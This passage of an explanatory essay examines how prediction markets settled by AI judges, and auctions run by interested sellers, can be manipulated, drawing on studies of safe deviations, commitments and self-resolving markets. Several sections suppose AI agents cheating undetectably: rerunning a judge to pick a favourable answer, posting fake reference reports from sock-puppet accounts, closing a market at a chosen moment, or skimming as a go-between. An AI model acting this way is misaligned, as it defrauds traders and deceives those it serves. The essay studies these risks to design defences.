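A platform could go further and draw the prompt at random from a public set after trading closes. If the set contained the 20 prompts in the example, the writer's chance of a YES in the ambiguous case would return to 30%. The writer could no longer choose the prompt that suited it best, though honest traders would have more prompts to test.

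### Planted evidence

An attacker can also change what the judge reads without tampering with the judge itself. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. According to Astral Codex Ten, the maps briefly showed the town as captured a few hours before the contract resolved, although Russia had certainly not taken it. The contract resolved YES, and the supposed advance disappeared from the maps. The institute said the update was unapproved and fired a staff member. An AI judge that followed the contract's rules would also have wrongly resolved it YES.

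In April 2026, a contract on the temperature in Paris relied on a single airport sensor. Its readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. Gensyn reports that authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

Hall proposes giving the model several independent sources, since planting a story in many major outlets is expensive. This makes manipulation harder, but it can make the contract more ambiguous because sources may disagree, as they did about Venezuela. The contract's writer also chooses the sources, so a writer with a position can name one that is easy to influence.

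Using several models gives little protection against planted evidence if they all read the same pages. Kota didn't test this, but suggests that if a false article convinced only two of the three models, their disagreement might serve as a warning. An article that convinced all three would produce no warning.

### Retired models and changing answers

Recording a model's name on a blockchain doesn't keep it available. Gensyn's instructions for its market platform, Delphi, list GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 as possible judges, and their developers have since released newer models. If a developer withdraws a model before a contract ends, someone has to choose a replacement after traders have taken their positions. A developer could also alter a model that only it can run, which would be especially worrying if the contract concerned its own products.

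Models that anyone can download avoid both problems, because traders can keep a copy, but they tend to be weaker. Gensyn's *Create a Market* uses the example of Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that runs without internet access on Delphi. A contract could also name a substitute judge in advance, or promise refunds if the original is no longer available.

Even a model that hasn't changed may give different answers to the same prompt. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* traces this to the chips that run the models, which carry out thousands of calculations at once. Slight differences in the order of those calculations can change the answer, so the losing side could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of the disputes, though differences in its web searches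 may have contributed.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes a model's output identical every time. It requires the same type of chip for every run and fixes the order of the calculations. Anyone can challenge an answer, and independent verifiers then run the model again on secure hardware. If the results differ, the operator loses money it has deposited. Bankless reports that all 10,000 test runs matched.

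Exact reproducibility solves the problem for a fixed prompt and fixed evidence. But whoever assembles the evidence can still reorder the articles or cut a paragraph and see whether the answer changes. Reproducibility makes this search more reliable, because the model will give the same answer in public as it did in private.

### Delphi lets the creator run the judge

Someone has to run the model and report its answer to the smart contract. On Delphi, which Gensyn launched in April 2026, this can be the contract's creator, who has already chosen the model, the sources and the prompt. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide to the test version, the creator runs the prompt, pastes in the answer and selects the winning outcome. The creator can also hold shares. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that creators keep a position in return for the money they put in at the start, and often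 profit from it.

One person or agent can therefore write a contract, trade on it and resolve it using an AI judge's answer. If the judge is a model on a company's servers, the creator can run it several times and paste in the answer they prefer. If each run has a 30% chance of giving YES, five runs produce at least one YES 83% of the time. The guide doesn't describe any check that the answer is authentic or that the selected outcome matches it, although traders can read what the creator pasted.

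Delphi's alternative is a model that runs on the creator's computer and produces a receipt, which anyone can use to repeat the calculation. However, the creator has to collect the evidence by hand. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a contract on whether oil will exceed $120. If the price is $107 but the creator enters something else, the receipt will show only that the model reasoned correctly from the wrong number. Traders could easily catch that lie by looking up the price, but they would have more trouble proving that a creator had picked a misleading set of articles about an ambiguous event.

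Gensyn now also lets creators have an outside provider run the model, which makes repeated runs harder to hide, but the creator still writes the prompt. Creators earn 1.5% of trading volume, so those who want repeat business have a reason to be fair. Traders can check a creator's settlement rate, but that only shows how often the creator settled a market, so a creator who always ruled in its own favor could have a perfect rate.

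### AgentBet

AgentBet, a prototype that three developers built for a 2026 hackathon, uses an AI model at nearly every step. According to Chainlink's *AgentBet*, a program prompts Google's Gemini for trending topics every six hours and turns them into YES/NO contracts. Every four hours, another program prompts Gemini for trading strategies, and an agent bets if the stated confidence is above 60%. When a contract expires, Gemini searches the web and decides the outcome, and a smart contract pays the winners. Humans can bet alongside the agents. The prototype runs on a test network, so no real money is at stake.

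The project's description doesn't specify a version of Gemini, so traders can't test the judge in advance as Hall intended. It also doesn't mention an independent resolver, a bond for bad rulings or a chance to dispute them. AgentBet keeps a public record of whether each agent wins its bets, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts were correct. Another prototype in Chainlink's list of projects includes a way to dispute verdicts.

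The three jobs run as separate programs. Nothing in the description indicates that Gemini sees the agents' bets when it settles a contract, so it may have no opportunity to favor them. But the people who operate the programs could change that by adding the bets to the prompt or changing its wording.

Even with honest operators, agents that use Gemini have an advantage when a contract's wording is vague, because they are likely to read it the way the judge does. If shares that pay $1 cost 50 cents on either side, an agent that can predict the ruling 80% of the time expects to make 30 cents a share from people who are guessing. People can reduce this advantage by asking Gemini themselves, but then the price becomes a forecast of Gemini's opinion.

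Using another company's model as the judge would probably reduce the advantage without removing it. In Kota's test, when DeepSeek's model got a question wrong, Meta's Llama also got it wrong 77% of the time.

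## Auctions whose seller can break the rules unseen

On Delphi, a market's creator can run an AI judge several times and paste in whichever answer the creator prefers, and traders see only that answer. Economists have studied this kind of cheating most closely in auctions, where the seller both runs the sale and profits from it. Nearly all the research is about human sellers, but it defines exactly when someone can break their own rules without getting caught, and which rules make that unprofitable.

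In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder privately submits one bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. But the seller has read both bids, so she can invent a third bid of $99 and charge the winner $99. He can't tell that the bid is fake, because a real rival could have bid that much.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid. If he bid $100, the seller would gain nothing by inventing a rival bid of $99, and the winner would notice a charge of $101. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes the economist William Vickrey's 1961 remark that this format is "automatically self-policing".

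Second-price auctions are still attractive because they make bidding easy. A bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what he pays, so he can bid what the item is worth to him. In a first-price auction, he has to guess how far below that value he can bid and still win.

Real sellers have exploited what bidders cannot see. Akbarpour and Li repeat the confession of a Connecticut auctioneer who received high bids by mail from an elderly customer. He charged the man his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids to suggest more demand, and some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) cites the US Justice Department's 2023 suit against Google, which alleged that the company manipulated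 advertising auctions that its customers could not inspect.

### Safe deviations

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who telephones the bidders one at a time. Each bidder knows only what she told him, what he answered, whether he won and what he paid. Let θᵢ be the value of the item to bidder *i*, θ₋ᵢ its values to the others, and *o*ᵢ everything that bidder *i* observes. A way of breaking the rules is a *safe deviation* if, for every bidder and every possible set of values, there are some values θ̂₋ᵢ that the others might have had for which

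*o*ᵢ(seller deviates; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = *o*ᵢ(seller follows the rules; θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ).

A seller's deviation from the rules is safe if whatever each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is *credible* if the seller expects to earn at least as much by following the rules as by any safe deviation. She may still be able to cheat unseen in a credible auction, but she does not expect to earn more by doing so.

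The innocent explanations don't have to agree. In the example, the winner believes that someone bid $99, and the loser only knows that someone outbid him. If the two talked, they would find that neither had bid $99. But if a third bidder won't talk, the seller is safe, because she can attribute the invented bid to him. Akbarpour and Li show that a second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders share what they know.

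The definition also covers go-betweens. Suppose a seller gives a broker a price to pass on to a buyer, and the broker is meant to keep a 10% commission. The broker can quote the buyer a higher price and pocket the difference without either side knowing. An AI agent that negotiates with each side in a separate chat could do the same.

### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. In a static auction, each bidder acts once without learning anything about the others' bids. In a strategy-proof auction, honest bidding is always best. In a credible auction, the seller never gains by breaking the rules in a way that bidders can't detect.

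The theorem assumes that the seller has one item and wants revenue, that each bidder knows his own value, that the values come independently from the same probability distribution, and that only the winner pays. The auction must also be optimal, which means that no other auction with voluntary participation earns the seller more on average. The distribution must be regular, which means that θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ) rises with θ, where *F*(θ) is the probability that a value is at most θ and *f*(θ) is the density. The seller then does best by selling to the bidder with the highest value, provided that value exceeds a minimum price called the reserve.

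Under these assumptions, each pair of properties leads to a familiar auction:

| Auction, with the best reserve | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

No static auction can have all three properties, because honest bidding is best only if the winner's price depends on the other bids, and the seller sees every bid before she names the price. She can therefore charge the highest price that some set of rival bids would have justified. The only way to prevent this is to make the price depend on the winner's bid alone, but that gives him a reason to bid less than his value.

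An ascending auction avoids the problem because the price stops rising when only one bidder is left, so the seller never learns how much more he would have paid. The seller can still invent rival bids, but the remaining bidder may then quit and leave the item unsold.

Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, so the best reserve price is $50. The last rival quits at $60, so the remaining bidder's value is between $60 and $100. An honest seller collects $60. If she invents bids to push the price to $70, the bidder has a 75% chance of staying, so she expects only $52.50.

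The result depends on the reserve, however. If there had been no reserve and the rival had quit at $20, the seller could have tried to push the price to $50, with a 62.5% chance of success. She would have earned $31.25 on average, compared with $20 if she had followed the rules. The proof starts from the fact that bidders in an ascending auction do best by staying until the price reaches their value, whether or not the seller cheats. A profitable safe deviation would therefore still be profitable if she announced it in advance. That is impossible if the auction was already optimal.

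Neither solution suits every market. Advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for a rising price. According to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020), major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted results they could trust.

### Sealed envelopes and fines

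Ferreira and Weinberg escape the trilemma by adding one extra round and a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A bidder's computer combines the bid with a random number to produce a code that reveals nothing about the bid. The bidder can later prove what the bid was by disclosing it and the random number. Nobody with realistic computing power can find a different bid and random number that match the same code.

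Their deferred revelation auction works as follows:

1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to a bid.
2. The seller forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
3. Each bidder reveals the bid and the random number, and the seller forwards these too.
4. The highest revealed bid wins. With identical bidders, the winner pays the second-highest revealed bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.
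5. Anyone who committed to a bid but didn't reveal it pays a fine to the winner.

The seller can still invent bidders, but she has to choose their bids before she sees the real ones. The commitment scheme must also prevent her from using a real sealed bid to make a related one. With some schemes, a seller who receives a sealed bid of $100 can use it to make a sealed bid of $99 without knowing either number, then open hers after the bidder opens his.

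Without the fine, the seller could profit by cheating. Suppose the reserve is $1 and there is one real buyer, who values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability. An honest seller earns $1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of $2. If the buyer reveals a bid of $2, the seller reveals the fake bid too, and he pays $2. If he reveals $1, she claims that the other bidder has vanished, and he pays the reserve. She earns $1.50 on average. With a fine of $1, hiding the fake bid costs her as much as the sale brings in, so her average falls back to $1. The fine has to go to the winner, because a seller who fined her own fake bidder and kept the money would lose nothing.

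The fine needed depends on how often buyers have extremely high values. If such values are at least as rare as under an exponential distribution, a fine equal to the reserve is enough. If the seller knows that no buyer would pay more than a certain amount, a fine slightly above that amount is always enough.

But if very high values are common enough, no fine deters the seller. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, a buyer will pay at least *x* dollars with probability 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1, so every price earns $1 on average. The seller commits to *n* enormous fake bids, spaced far apart. If she then sees that the buyer can beat some of them, she hides the rest. She rarely makes a sale, but when she does, the price is enormous. Each fake bid adds almost $1 to her average revenue, and she hides bids so rarely that the fines average at most $1/*n*. With ten fake bids, she earns at least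 $9.80 on average instead of $1.

The seller also controls the messages. Chitra and colleagues describe how she can exploit this with two real bidders, A and B, who don't know of each other. Without telling B about A, she gets A to open his bid first, then invents a bidder C whose sealed bid is slightly above A's and presents C's bid to B. Her fake bid depends on a real one, which sealing the bids was supposed to prevent.

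One remedy is to have everyone post their commitments and revealed bids on a public channel, such as a blockchain, where the seller can add messages but can't delete or delay anyone else's. Bidders also deposit in advance any fine they might owe. This makes the auction credible for a wider range of buyers, including many whose values follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail than an exponential one. The auction is still not credible in some of the most extreme cases.

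### Sellers in the laboratory

Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested how people behave when a seller can cheat. They recruited 285 people at the University of East Anglia and put them in groups of two buyers and one seller. Each person kept the same role for ten rounds but met new, anonymous partners every time, so sellers had no reputation to protect. Each buyer received a random value from 0 to 100 tokens, and 20 tokens were worth £1.

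Some groups played a first-price auction and others a second-price auction, and the computer set the price in both. In a third version, the instructions described a second-price auction, but the buyers knew that the seller saw the bids, chose the winner and could charge anything up to the winning bid.

In theory, every seller in the third version should charge the full winning bid, and buyers should expect this and bid half their value, as in a first-price auction. The results were less extreme:

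| Auction | Average bid as a share of value | Average revenue, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest second-price | 101% | 36 |
| First-price | 74% | 50 |
| Second-price with a seller who can cheat | 83% | 53 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 23 overcharged every time, 22 sometimes did, and three never did. On average, they took about 60% of the gap between the two bids. With bids of $100 and $60, that would mean charging $84. Only six took the whole gap every time. Each extra ten tokens in the gap made cheating about four percentage points more likely.

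Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers held back because they disliked breaking a rule. They repeated the experiment with 72 more people, keeping the seller's powers but removing the rule that the winner should pay the lower bid. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers cut their bids to 75% of what the item was worth to them. The written rule had therefore restrained sellers even though nobody could enforce it, which is hard to explain if they were only being generous to buyers.

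A separate honesty test poorly predicted which sellers would cheat. Sellers saw a random number from one to ten and were paid half the number they reported, in pounds. Although 43 of the 48 told the truth, at least 40 of those 43 overcharged a buyer at least once. The truthful sellers did take about 33 percentage points less of the gap than the five who lied. An AI agent that passes a test for lying might likewise bias a ruling that nobody could prove wrong, but we can't tell from this experiment whether AI agents share people's reluctance to break a stated rule.

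### Secret costs and side deals

Akbarpour and Li assume that the bidders know the seller's best reserve price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops it, since the seller of a house, for example, may privately know how much she would like to keep it. Without this assumption, even a first-price auction is no longer credible.

Their example has two bidders, each of whom values the item at $300 or $600 with equal probability (the amounts here are 300 times the originals). The item is worth either nothing or $210 to the seller. If it is worth nothing, her best reserve price is $300, and a bidder with the high value bids $500. If it is worth $210, her best reserve is $600.

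Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller and the first bidder offers $500. If she is honest, she will get $500 whatever the second bidder does. But she can falsely tell the second bidder that the reserve is $600. If there is an even chance that he pays it, her expected revenue rises to $550, because she still gets $500 if he refuses. Neither bidder can detect the lie. Bidders who expect it will bid less, so her inability to commit to the rules eventually costs her money too.

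An ascending auction remains credible here because the seller can return to the first bidder and let the two bidders compete. The seller in a first-price auction can also solve the problem by publicly announcing the reserve price before she talks to anyone.

But a public announcement doesn't prevent a side deal. Before announcing the reserve, the seller could approach the first bidder, who values the item at $600. She offers to announce a reserve of $600 and secretly sell him the item for $444 if the other bidder doesn't meet the reserve. He buys at that price half the time, so his average gain is $78, compared with $75 in the honest auction. The seller's average revenue rises from $500 to $522. Their combined gain of $25 comes from the other bidder, who would sometimes have won at $500 and must now pay $600.

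Banchio and colleagues call an auction strongly credible if it is credible and the seller and a single bidder can never both gain from a secret deal of this kind. The best ascending auction meets this standard, but a first-price auction with public announcements may not.

*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for digital platforms, which may collect information from a user long before setting a price. The platform can't commit to a pricing rule, so it can choose any price after hearing the bids, though the buyer may refuse it. A first-price auction fails this test. If two bidders have values between $0 and $100 and each bids half of his value, a bid of $40 reveals a value of $80. The platform can then ask for $80, and the bidder can do no better than accept. If there is only one buyer, and his value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the platform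 always charges $50, whatever he has told it.

### Markets where AI agents shop

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to markets where software buys computing services. In its main example, an AI agent on someone's phone bids for sensor data and computing power in a smart building. Suppliers bundle these services, and a marketplace operator sells them. The services share limited capacity, so serving one customer can leave less for another. The trilemma also holds in these markets when customers compete for that capacity.

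In simulated markets, an operator that invented bids raised its revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created. The services still went to the same customers, so the cheating only moved money from them to the operator. Any one customer would find a loss of that size hard to notice, but the losses could add up over millions of small purchases.

Lovén and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a public record of commitments like the one in the deferred revelation auction. In their tests, the record exposed altered messages, but invented bidders got through once the researchers removed the check against a list of registered participants. The other is to ensure that the operator earns nothing from higher prices. This fails if the operator has any stake in the revenue, however small.

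Neither remedy stops a supplier from driving up prices by understating its capacity. A public record can prove how much capacity the supplier reported, but not how much it had. To prevent this, someone has to know the supplier's costs and pay the supplier in a way that makes hiding capacity unprofitable.

### A ruling with an innocent explanation

A resolver faces a similar problem. Its safe deviations are rulings that each trader could attribute to an honest reading of the criteria, which is possible only in ambiguous cases. In such a case, a resolver who holds YES shares can profit by ruling YES, and every trader can believe that an honest resolver would have done the same. Unless something offsets that profit, a contract that might end ambiguously is not credible if its resolver holds shares.

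Traders gain much less than bidders do from sharing what they know. Bidders can expose an invented bid because together they know every real one. Traders have usually all read the same news, and none of them knows how the resolver would have ruled if it had held no shares. They could learn that only from a long record of its rulings and bets.

The ascending auction has no close equivalent either. It works because a bidder can quit while the seller is cheating him. By the time a resolver rules, the traders have already paid. Some may have sold their shares before the ruling, but then the buyers bear the loss.

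A contract that pays according to a published number is a better counterpart to the first-price auction. Each trader can work out what he is owed, just as a winning bidder knows what he should pay. The resolver has no discretion, although someone may still be able to move the number, as traders did with Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts.

### Commitments, deposits and strict rules

Public commitments work for anything the resolver or writer decides for itself. Daskalakis, Fishelson and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue*, describe an auction with an entry fee. If the seller sets the fee after reading the bids, she can charge a bidder who stands to gain $1,400 a fee of $1,399 and claim that the other bids required it. Posting the fee beforehand prevents this. Similarly, a writer can fix the criteria, or an AI judge's prompt, before trading begins. A resolver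 could also publish in advance how it would rule on a list of possible endings, which would leave it less room to favor its own shares, at least in the cases it had thought of.

A commitment can prove only what someone said. This is enough in an auction, because a bid is whatever the bidder says it is. But a commitment can't establish what happened in the world, or whether a truce with Lebanon counts as a cease-fire with Hezbollah. A resolver that has committed to a ruling can prove that it didn't change the ruling later, but the ruling may have been dishonest from the start.

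Deposits have a similar limit. In a deferred revelation auction, a program can automatically take the deposit of a bidder who fails to reveal a sealed bid. It can also punish a resolver that misses a deadline or posts a ruling different from the recorded output of its AI judge. But no program can detect a biased reading, so someone would have to judge it, as with the resolution bonds proposed on Manifold.

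The auction research also offers two lessons for designing a deposit. A forfeited deposit should go to the people who were cheated, since an agent that also controls the account receiving it would only be paying itself. A fixed deposit can't deter cheating when the possible gain has no limit. UMA's typical bond is $750 whether the contract is worth thousands of dollars or millions.

Rules that leave no discretion carry over best, if anyone can check whether the operator followed them. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (Ferreira and Parkes, 2023) studies exchanges on a blockchain, where the operator who assembles each batch of trades can choose the order of the trades. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and the exchange sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A user who buys ten tokens should pay $1,111. If the operator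 buys ten first, the user pays $1,389, and the operator then sells its own ten for $1,389, making a profit of $278.

Ferreira and Parkes propose a rule for the order of trades. Whenever earlier purchases have raised the price above its starting level, the next trade must be a sale, if any sales remain. An operator that bought ahead of a user would have to sell the tokens back before the user's turn, and would make nothing. Anyone can check the order from the public record and prove a violation. The rule ensures that whenever an operator gains by including a user's trade, the user gets at least as good a price as if that trade had been the only one. Ferreira and Parkes also prove that no ordering rule can eliminate every profit for the operator.

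A contract can have a similarly strict rule, such as paying YES if a named web page shows a certain figure at noon. Traders could then check the ruling themselves. But a strict rule can give the wrong answer, as it did when the government website named in the shutdown contract was updated a day late.

### Neutral resolvers

In 1961, Vickrey suggested handing the auction to someone with no stake in the result. Akbarpour and Li doubt that this works well. Running a sale takes effort that the seller can't easily monitor, so auction houses receive a percentage of the price, which gives them the same reason as the seller to inflate it. The problem is easier to avoid in a prediction market, because a resolver can receive the same fee whichever side wins.

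But side deals threaten this arrangement too. In the earlier example, ruling YES in every ambiguous case raised the average value of 1,000 YES shares from $300 to $400. A trader who had bought them for $300 could secretly pay the resolver $50 to promise such rulings and still expect to make $50. A ban on trading by resolvers would not cover this, because the resolver never owns a share.

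## Markets that settle on a later participant's forecast

A market with no resolver would leave traders with nobody to bribe, and it could also cover questions whose answers nobody can check. No one can observe how an election would have gone without foreign interference, and most people who bet on the climate in 2100 would not live to see the result. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people according to a later participant's forecast rather than the true answer, which is never revealed. Their theory isn't specific to AI, and most experiments on similar markets have used people.

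### How the market scores a forecast

Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with any private information, reports a single probability of YES and leaves. After each report, the market has a fixed probability α of closing. The last one to report becomes the reference participant.

Suppose someone moves the forecast from *p* to *q*, and the reference participant later reports *r*. That person earns

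*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

points, which the market's sponsor converts into money at a fixed rate. This is the cross-entropy market scoring rule. An ordinary market with logarithmic scoring pays ln(*q*/*p*) if the answer is YES and the other logarithm if it is NO. The new rule pays a weighted average of the two, as if YES were true with probability *r*. The same market can also sell shares, and a reference report of 0.8 then makes each YES share pay 80 cents.

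For example, if a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the reference participant reports 0.8, the trader earns 0.8 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.6, or about 0.167. If the reference participant reports 0.3, the trader loses about 0.257. The trader breaks even if the reference participant reports about 0.60. The trader's best report is the value they expect *r* to have, whatever the current forecast.

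The last *k* participants receive a flat fee because too few people came after them to provide an independent check. A sponsor who wants to score *T* people on average sets α = 1/(*T* + *k*). With *T* = 80 and *k* = 20, the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, and each participant has an 82% chance of being scored instead of receiving the fee. Nobody knows who will be among the last 20, so even the eventual reference participant has a reason to report carefully.

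### Why honesty can be the best reply

The scoring rule rewards traders for predicting the reference participant's forecast, not the truth. A trader should give the same forecast either way if the reference participant is honest and knows everything the trader knows and more. If a rational trader expected new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction, they would already have moved it. Their best guess of a better-informed participant's forecast is therefore their own forecast.

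However, later participants read the trader's report, so a lie can change *r*. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 0.5, and the first participant receives a clue that should move their forecast to either 0.49 or 0.99. If the honest forecast is 0.49, reporting it earns almost nothing, but reporting 0.99 earns about 0.64 points because the second participant, who knows almost nothing, nearly copies it.

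The solution is to put many informed people between the trader and the end of the market. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a trader's own belief and the forecast they expect from the reference participant is at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)^*k*

where η is the smallest probability of any clue under either answer, so a larger η means that no clue is very decisive. δ measures how well the least informative participant's clue separates YES from NO. As *k* grows, the gap shrinks toward zero. If everyone's clue is right 80% of the time, η and δ are both 0.2, and 21 later participants are enough to bring the gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

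Each participant has a limited number of possible clues, so any believable lie differs from the truth by at least some minimum amount and has a minimum cost. Once *k* is large enough, a liar gains less than this cost by influencing the reference participant. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else reports honestly and believes the earlier reports.

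The proof assumes that participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and that their clues are independent given the true answer. It also assumes that they start with the same beliefs and know this about one another. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such a market cannot be truthful without these shared starting beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such schemes, reports that shared starting beliefs are rare in practice. Public data from forecasting studies show that people often begin with very different beliefs about the same question.

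### Control of the last report

Suppose an AI agent runs such a market, trades in it under one name and supplies the reference report under another. Its trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. A human who has good evidence for NO then moves it to 0.4, and many others follow. An honest reference participant would report 0.3, but the agent's fake identity reports 0.99:

| Participant | Points if the reference report is 0.3 | Points if it is 0.99 |
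|---|---|---|
| Agent's trader, from 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.257 | +0.328 |
| Human, from 0.7 to 0.4 | +0.317 | −0.547 |

The agent's trader earns 0.328 points whatever the truth is. If someone else funds the market, those points are the agent's profit. If the agent funds the market, the 0.328 points only move between its own accounts, but the agent gains the 0.547 points that the human loses. The agent doesn't have to collect that loss from a human who bought shares, because the human has already paid for them.

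The market has no outside resolver, but whoever supplies the reference report still decides who gets paid. The human can't dispute that report by citing the facts, because the market is for questions whose facts nobody can establish. A reference report of 0.99 could come from an honest person with strong evidence.

Random closing partly protects against outsiders, who can't know which report will be the last. But an outsider who adds nine fake reports after every real one will supply the reference report about 90% of the time, and some of the fake accounts will also collect the flat fee. Chen and colleagues' simulation had a similar problem, as paying an information gatherer for each report led it to repeat itself. On average, 2.22 of the up to 60 contracts in each simulated world settled wrongly, compared with 0.80 when the gatherer was paid only for new evidence.

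Fake reports do damage even when a real person reports last, because the truthful equilibrium requires people to believe any earlier report that could have come from a clue its sender might have had. Five fake participants who each appear to have evidence that doubles the odds would raise the forecast of a later participant who believes them from 30% to about 93%.

An agent that runs the market can close it just after its own fake account has reported and claim that the random draw came out that way, so it doesn't need to flood the market. This is a safe deviation because participants see only that the market closed, which could have happened after any report. A public lottery number drawn after each report would prevent this, but the agent could still use fake accounts.

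Random closing works better against bribing real participants. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 in the market that has a 1% chance of closing after each report, and a briber wants a participant to report 0.99. If everyone else stays honest and the reference report is about 0.3, the participant loses 2.6 points whenever the market scores the lie. A bribe paid only if that participant is last would have to exceed 214 points. A much smaller bribe would work if participants expected others to accept it too, since 0.99 would then be the forecast to match.

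Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a designer with *k* trusted people could place them at the end of the market. This would defeat the fake accounts, but it would also bring back a panel of resolvers, and whoever picks the panel would have the power to settle the market.

If the truth is available for some questions, a sponsor could also check some markets against it. Suppose the answer is always NO and the agent always makes the trade in the table. It loses 0.511 points when a check reveals the truth and gains 0.328 otherwise, so the checks would have to cover about 39% of markets to make the scheme unprofitable. A sponsor could do better by paying only in the markets it checks and raising the stakes to compensate. As Lehmann points out, honest forecasting remains the best strategy even when a check is unlikely, as long as payment depends on the check. A fake reference report would then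 earn nothing, but this method can't work for questions that will never have a known answer.

### Agreeing on a meaningless number

Truthful reporting is one equilibrium among several. If everyone expects the reference participant to say 0.9 regardless of the evidence, then everyone should say 0.9. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that this equilibrium is unattractive because people earn points only by changing the forecast, so those who repeat it get zero.

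The first participant is an exception, because moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 earns about 0.368 points if everyone else repeats 0.9. An agent that opens a market funded by someone else can easily make the first report itself and repeat it from its other accounts, which don't need to earn anything. The sponsor would then pay for a forecast that contains no information.

A designer could pay people sooner by scoring each report against the one a fixed number of places later, but this allows a worse outcome. If that number is even, participants can alternate between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. Each report then reverses the previous one and exactly matches the one it is scored against, earning about 1.76 points from the sponsor. If participants alternated between 0 and 1, the payments would be infinite. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore prefer a single reference participant for the whole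 market, which limits what the sponsor can lose.

They also compare their design with two parallel markets on the same question, each of which scores its participants against someone in the other. Participants can't see the other market's forecasts, so a trader can't mislead the reference participant. But the trader has a reason to hedge. Suppose the starting forecast is 0.5 and a trader's clue, which is right 80% of the time, points to YES, so the trader puts the probability of YES at 0.8. A reference participant with one such clue of their own would report 0.8 or 0.2, and the trader expects an average of about 0.61. The trader therefore expects a better score from reporting 0.61 than from reporting 0.8.

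The hedging disappears if the reference participant has enough clues, just as the incentive to mislead does in a single market. Srinivasan and colleagues see no deep difference in incentives between the two designs, and choose one market because two would each collect only half the information. Parallel markets would make an attack by an outsider a little harder, since the outsider would need accounts in both, but they would not protect against an agent that runs both markets.

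### Experiments with people

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, examined an earlier design in which a market settles on its own closing price. They worried that traders, like UMA's voters, would only try to guess what the others would say. But they suggested that traders would probably answer the question honestly, because its wording is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed. The six traders in their experiment behaved much as they did in ordinary markets, though Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions.

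Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, a larger study, found that self-resolving and ordinary markets were almost equally accurate on average. According to Lehmann, the traders used play money to predict the share of black balls in an urn after seeing a few draws. Most failed a test on the rules, so they may not have realized that their market would settle on its own price. Another experiment, with 78 participants, tested three self-resolving designs, all of which did slightly worse than an ordinary market. None of the self-resolving groups beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge to combine.

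People learn to exploit payments for agreement when it is easy. In one simple game that Lehmann reviews, players were paid based on how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group with fixed pay was more honest. However, the players had many rounds to learn, and honesty took no effort, which favored fixed pay.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that Ezra Karger, one of the designers of the 2023 market, ran with others on 1,284 people. Some participants earned more for accurately predicting the forecasts of a panel with an excellent record, and others for accurately predicting the truth. The first group was only slightly less accurate, and the difference could have been due to chance. This supports the idea that a well-informed forecast can stand in for the truth. But the researchers chose the panel,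 and participants had good reason to think it knew more than they did.

None of these experiments tested the 2023 rules, under which the market closes at random and the last participants receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step. An experiment could also let some participants secretly control a second account and measure how often they use it.

### Copies of one model

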